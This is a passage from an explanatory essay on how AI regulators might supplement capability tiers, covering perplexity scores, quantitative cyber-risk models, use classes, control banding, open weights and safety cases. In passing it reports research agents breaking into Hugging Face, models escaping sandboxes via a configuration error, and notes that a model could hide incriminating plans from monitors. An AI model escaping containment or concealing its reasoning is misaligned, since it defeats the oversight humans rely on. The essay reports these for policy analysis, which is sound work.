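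Risk can also build up before a model reaches a capability threshold. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before being fully automated. Anthropic has sometimes guarded against this, for example by writing sabotage reports for models it had placed below its old research threshold.

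There is little direct evidence of how officials read the ratings. Lawmakers in the EU and California seem to understand the limits of their compute thresholds, since both have recognised that a model below them may be dangerous. But developers below the EU's compute threshold or California's revenue threshold generally don't have to assess catastrophic risks, so officials may get no more warning about a dangerous model from one of these developers than about a harmless one.

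## What could replace or supplement tiers?

A model just below a threshold may escape closer study even if millions of people use it or anyone can download it. Regulators could grade capability more finely, estimate the harm directly, or base duties on how people use a system and who can access it. Most of these alternatives need information that capability tests don't provide, and some of it doesn't exist until after release.

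### A continuous score

The smallest change would be to drop the tiers and report the underlying scores. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical, OpenAI's top cyber tier. That shared rating doesn't show whether one has greater cyber capability than the other, but a score could.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

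perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. At 50% the perplexity is 2, so a lower score means better prediction. Testers can use text written after a model's training ended, so the model can't have memorised it, and they won't run out of new text the way they run out of hard biology questions. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores although they help competitors see where the company stands.

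Perplexity, like training compute, has the weakness that models with the same score become more capable over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured this in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, comparing their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the perplexity of their base models (the models before post-training, which teaches them to reason and follow instructions). At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

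The gap can be much wider for a single dangerous skill, judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the two presumably share a base model and therefore a base perplexity. Yet K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test and its predecessor scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Any single score will also hide whether a model's strength lies in biology or in cyberattacks, which is why Anthropic gave up its single ladder. Developers could also manipulate perplexity. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

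A score could also smooth out the jump in requirements at a tier boundary. If a company had to devote one more percentage point of its computing to safety for every point its best model gained, models at 204 and 206 would face nearly the same requirement. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, starting at 25% once models reach 205 on the Epoch index and rising from there. It assumes that danger doubles every 5 points, which ptd admits is heavily simplified. On that assumption, danger would grow about 147-fold between GPT-6 Astra, at 169, and the starting point of 205. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, it would grow about 12-fold. Even if the index measures ability well, nobody knows how much harm a given rise in score would add.

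Some duties can't be applied by degree. A company either releases a model or holds it back, so a continuous score still needs a cut-off for that decision, but the cut-off can differ between duties.

### Shared limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under its two principles, as described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the shared measure and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

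These are still tiers and would predict harm no better than the existing ones, but they would bind everyone. Anthropic's commitments to delay don't apply if one close rival is careless, whereas a shared limit would hold back the rival too, so the careful company wouldn't be at a disadvantage. It is also sensible to set a limit at the point where people can no longer follow what a model is doing, because they then lose a safeguard against many kinds of misbehaviour. But perplexity could miss the change that the first threshold is about, because a model could become harder to monitor without getting better at predicting text, for example by learning to leave incriminating plans out of its written reasoning.

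Constantin notes that OpenAI has not settled where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, given that the proposal is less than a week old. Still, if limits loosen whenever safety methods improve, someone other than the developer has to judge whether they have improved.

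### Estimating the harm itself

Koessler and colleagues start with the harm, using risk thresholds to limit how likely and how severe it may be. For instance, a threshold might require that a model add no more than a few percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of damage. British nuclear regulators use such limits, treating a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

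Koessler and colleagues considered AI risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases in this way. They recommended agreeing on a tolerable risk, working out which capabilities would exceed it, and then testing for those capabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society will tolerate $500 million a year of extra damage from one kind of attack, and expects 1,000 attempts a year and $10 million of damage from each success. The chance of success must then stay below 5%, so the capability threshold belongs at the test score where experts expect attackers to succeed 5% of the time. Anyone who disagrees with the threshold can say which of the three numbers they dispute, whereas it is hard to identify the source of a disagreement when a threshold refers to "significant" help.

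Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) have since built models of this kind for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided the field into nine scenarios, including ransomware and infrastructure disruption. For each one, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of getting through every step and the damage from a success. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the procedure. Researchers first estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how each number would change if the attackers had an AI system with a given benchmark score. Finally, a computer randomly draws a value for each number from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible results.

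In seven of the nine scenarios, 2025 AI systems increased the expected damage. All four factors contributed, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained the most, so a threshold based only on beginners would miss part of the increase.

The estimates rest on very little expert evidence. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI, but for only one scenario. For the others, the team used language models to play the experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models' risk estimates were lower and more confident than the humans', especially for more capable AI. The method is therefore least reliable for the strongest systems, the ones companies most need to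 assess. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Multiplying guesses also compounds their errors. If each of four guesses could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, their product could be off by a factor of 81 when all the errors run in the same direction, and typically by a factor of about 9 when they are independent. With independent errors, an estimate of $500 million would mean a range of about $56 million to $4.5 billion.

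Tiers also depend on a company's guesses about what counts as meaningful help and how much harm would follow, but those guesses are harder to see. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. They also object that companies which test only capability never measure risk, and so can't tell how much their safeguards reduce it. Numerical estimates seem most useful for choosing between safeguards and for arguing about where a threshold should be. They would be easy to abuse as a test that a particular model must pass. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit gives companies an incentive to estimate low, and a calculation with four uncertain inputs leaves more room for adjustment than Anthropic had when one indicator came out at 1.97.

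### Periodic reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports rely more on argument than on calculation. Under its February 2026 policy, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models together and assesses, threat by threat, how dangerous they are with their current safeguards, so it can warn of a growing danger before any model crosses a threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to the August report as an example of Anthropic's efforts to inform the public.

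The public gets only a redacted version, though. Prose reports are also hard to compare between companies, and an alarming one doesn't automatically trigger any action. They can also go out of date quickly. If the task horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about threefold between reports six months apart.

### Classes based on use

The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. It requires chatbots and some other systems to make clear that they are AI. Most remaining uses carry few or no duties. These classes seem to cover more of the recorded incidents than capability tiers do.

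Firms often can't tell which risk class their AI systems belong in. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe (2023) reviewed 106 AI systems used in business. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety, where a mistake could matter a good deal. The institute worked from a draft of the Act, so the figures may be different now. The final text exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This spares harmless systems, but firms must also judge whether the exemption applies.

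General-purpose models fit this approach badly because they have no single use and criminals won't declare what they use them for. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier models are immature.

Use classes also tend to miss what happens inside companies and governments. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. The AI Act exempts both systems used only for military or national security purposes and most research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in such a test, so they had no use class.

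### Safeguards for each user and stage

A developer can adjust its safeguards to the setting without classifying every use. OpenAI already gives vetted security professionals a less restricted version of Astra than ordinary customers get. OpenAI's account, published on 18 November, extends this approach to the period before release, and EconoTimes describes its three stages.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
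|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Monitoring of all activity by frontier research models, automatic pauses if one reaches the internet, and tests in which teams of models try to escape |
| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Earlier tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Outside users | Further safety tests, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |

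A model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move. These rules can protect against a research model without a tier, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, monitors detected that another research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. By November, the company was also monitoring all internal use of models with tools, which closed much of the gap its earlier rules had left between Sol and Astra.

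The September case also shows that isolation can fail even after a company has tightened it. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. That is far more than OpenAI had published by mid-October, though the two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident. Rules based on who the user is can also fail, because someone who steals a vetted customer's account gets that customer's access.

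### Control banding

Workplace regulators have for decades combined hazard and exposure in a simple scheme called control banding, meant for small firms that handle chemicals but can't afford to have an expert measure the air. Under COSHH Essentials, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced in 1999, a firm uses a chemical's hazard classification to place it in a hazard group from A to E. The firm then selects the option that matches the amount in use (grams, kilograms or tonnes, or the equivalent for liquids) and how easily the chemical spreads as dust or vapour. A table converts these answers into one of four approaches: general ventilation, extraction at the source, enclosed equipment or expert advice. The same chemical may need only general ventilation when a worker handles a few millilitres, but enclosed equipment when a factory handles it by the cubic metre.

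The scheme predicts a range of airborne concentrations for each combination, so researchers can test it. Tischer, Bredendiek-Kämper and Poppek (2003), in *Evaluation of the HSE COSHH Essentials Exposure Predictive Model*, compared the predictions with measurements from German workplaces and found that most exposures were within or below the predicted range. Jones and Nicas (2006), in *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations*, were less reassured after examining American data on degreasing metal and filling bags. Some workplaces had exposures above the predicted range despite using extraction. Having the recommended equipment evidently doesn't guarantee that it works, and the same is true of an AI company's filters.

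A regulator could build a similar table for AI that combines a model's capability tier with its release plan. A model in the High tier might need identity checks and logs if released only to vetted users, and might also need filters and constant monitoring if released publicly. Cox's problem with combined bands matters less here because the table prescribes precautions and doesn't rank anything, and a firm that installs slightly too much ventilation wastes only a little money. The lack of data is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can sample attackers' attempts the way a hygienist samples the air a worker breathes.

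### Counting users

EU law already uses reach as a criterion. The Commission can consider the number of users when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

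Such a test would have singled out ChatGPT when GPT-4o was responding badly to suicidal users, although OpenAI's tiers rated the model only Medium. Who the users are also matters. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with 50,000 child users might deserve more attention than a coding assistant with a million programmers.

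Nobody knows how many users a model will have until they arrive, so a duty that begins at a certain number of users may begin after much of the harm. ChatGPT's weekly audience, for example, grew about sixfold in less than two years. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by looking at the release plan, because a company knows before launch whether it will offer the model to the public, to vetted customers or as a download.

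### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Publishing a model's weights for download is the hardest form of release to reverse. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company first reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It did this by removing material about them from the training data, which lowered the model's hacking score from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin.

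The method suits open-weight models because users can remove a filter and run the model without monitoring, but they can't draw out knowledge it never acquired. The effect was modest, though, as K3.1 Pro can still do about nine-tenths of what it could before. A skilled team could probably restore some of the lost capability with further training.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra is still very probably better at hacking, given its record against hardened targets, so capability alone would put it in the higher tier. Exposure makes the comparison less clear. The default version of Astra completes very few requests for exploits, and OpenAI can ban a user or repair a filter overnight. Moonshot can't do either for copies of K3.1 Pro that other people hold. The model's size offers some protection, since about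 3 trillion parameters at one byte each take up 3 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people will have to rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor them, but a government or a rich criminal group could run its own copy.

Controlled access works only until someone steals the model's weights. An exposure-based scheme that gave full credit for it would place the fewest requirements on the companies whose weights are most worth stealing.

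### Society's defences

Risk can also change as defenses improve, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Our principles* calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and for using AI models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Software defenders have already begun this work. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes how frontier AI systems found serious flaws in the internet's core infrastructure, which were then reported for repair in a wave of disclosures that some people call "Black October". Ball works for OpenAI but was giving his own views.

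If a model can find 100 flaws and defenders repair 90 of them before attackers get an equally good model, the attackers have 10 left to use, but the model's tier stays the same. Repairs help only where people install them, however, and a published flaw shows attackers where to look on every machine that is out of date. Biological defences take longer because someone has to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines, masks or air filters.

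Regulators should therefore be wary of counting defences that are only expected. Google counted such defences when it chose the security for its cyber level. Its expectations may prove right, but a company under pressure to release a model will find it easy to be optimistic about what the rest of society will do. Counting only defences already in place would be safer. Assessors would also need to recheck those defences, since they can weaken.

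### Ranking three systems

The figures below are invented. System A is the most capable model and is available only to vetted customers. System B is weaker but has open weights, and System C is a much weaker chatbot with a huge audience. Expected harm is attempts × chance of success × harm per success, minus the share that safeguards stop.

| | A: vetted access | B: open weights | C: mass-market chatbot |
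|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by capability | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attempts per year | 100 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of success without safeguards | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Harm per success | $50 million | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Share stopped by safeguards | 95% | 5% | 60% |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $950 million | $200 million |
| Rank by expected harm | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The most capable system drops from first place to last because of safeguards. Without them, the three systems would cause $2 billion, $1 billion and $500 million of harm, from most to least capable.

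The new ranking is fragile. If B attracted 200 attempts a year instead of 2,000, its expected harm would be $95 million and it would rank last. Nobody could confidently predict before release which of those cases would occur. A's rank depends on its security. If thieves stole its weights, attempts rose to 2,000 and the safeguards disappeared, A would cause $40 billion of harm a year. A yearly chance of theft of just over 2% would be enough to return A to first place.

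A regulator who wants to know where harm is occurring should prefer the second ranking, because it includes the factors that determine harm. The first ranking is better for deciding which model weights to guard most heavily before release, since it requires only the capability tests and puts the system with the worst possible failure at the top.

### When a tier triggers a fuller assessment

Early measures that take little effort could be used to decide which systems get the later, more demanding ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest something similar, with compute as a first filter, capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk estimates given more weight as they become more reliable. OpenAI's policies include parts of this approach. Its governance framework depends on legal compute thresholds, while OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them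 and may define catastrophic risk differently. A model outside one framework can therefore still fall under the other. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it also examined how the model behaved, how well filters resisted misuse and whether monitors worked.

The second stage could be a safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Continuing the run triggers the requirement, so a research model would need the documents before anyone had rated it.

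A stronger version would require a company to halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this to fail. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on judgement without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let the work go on. Companies would then continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. Checking only at release could also be too late.

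This is a serious objection to using a safety case as the only barrier. It is weaker when the assessment helps to choose safeguards, because even a partial answer is useful. An assessor who can't establish that a model is safe may still discover that its monitor fails to mark urgent alerts as urgent, which the company can fix.

Much depends on who assesses the models. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace and rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This is a pilot, and OpenAI invited the assessors. A legal right of access would matter most when a company wants to hide something. Amodei wants legislation, arguing that whether people can misuse a model depends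 on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with access like that of employees.

A fuller assessment helps only if something triggers it. A scheme triggered only by a high capability tier would still have missed GPT-4o's conversations about suicide and Grok's sexualised images. It needs other triggers, such as a planned open-weight release, a very large or vulnerable audience, access to sensitive systems, or a serious incident. Regulators can check release plans in advance and check access when it is granted, but they will learn about audiences and incidents only as audiences form and incidents occur.

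More triggers also mean more work, and the EU's small evaluation unit could not study every popular chatbot and downloadable model in depth. Most systems would have to get a short review and standard precautions. Control banding works similarly, where a firm calls in an expert only when the table indicates that it needs one.
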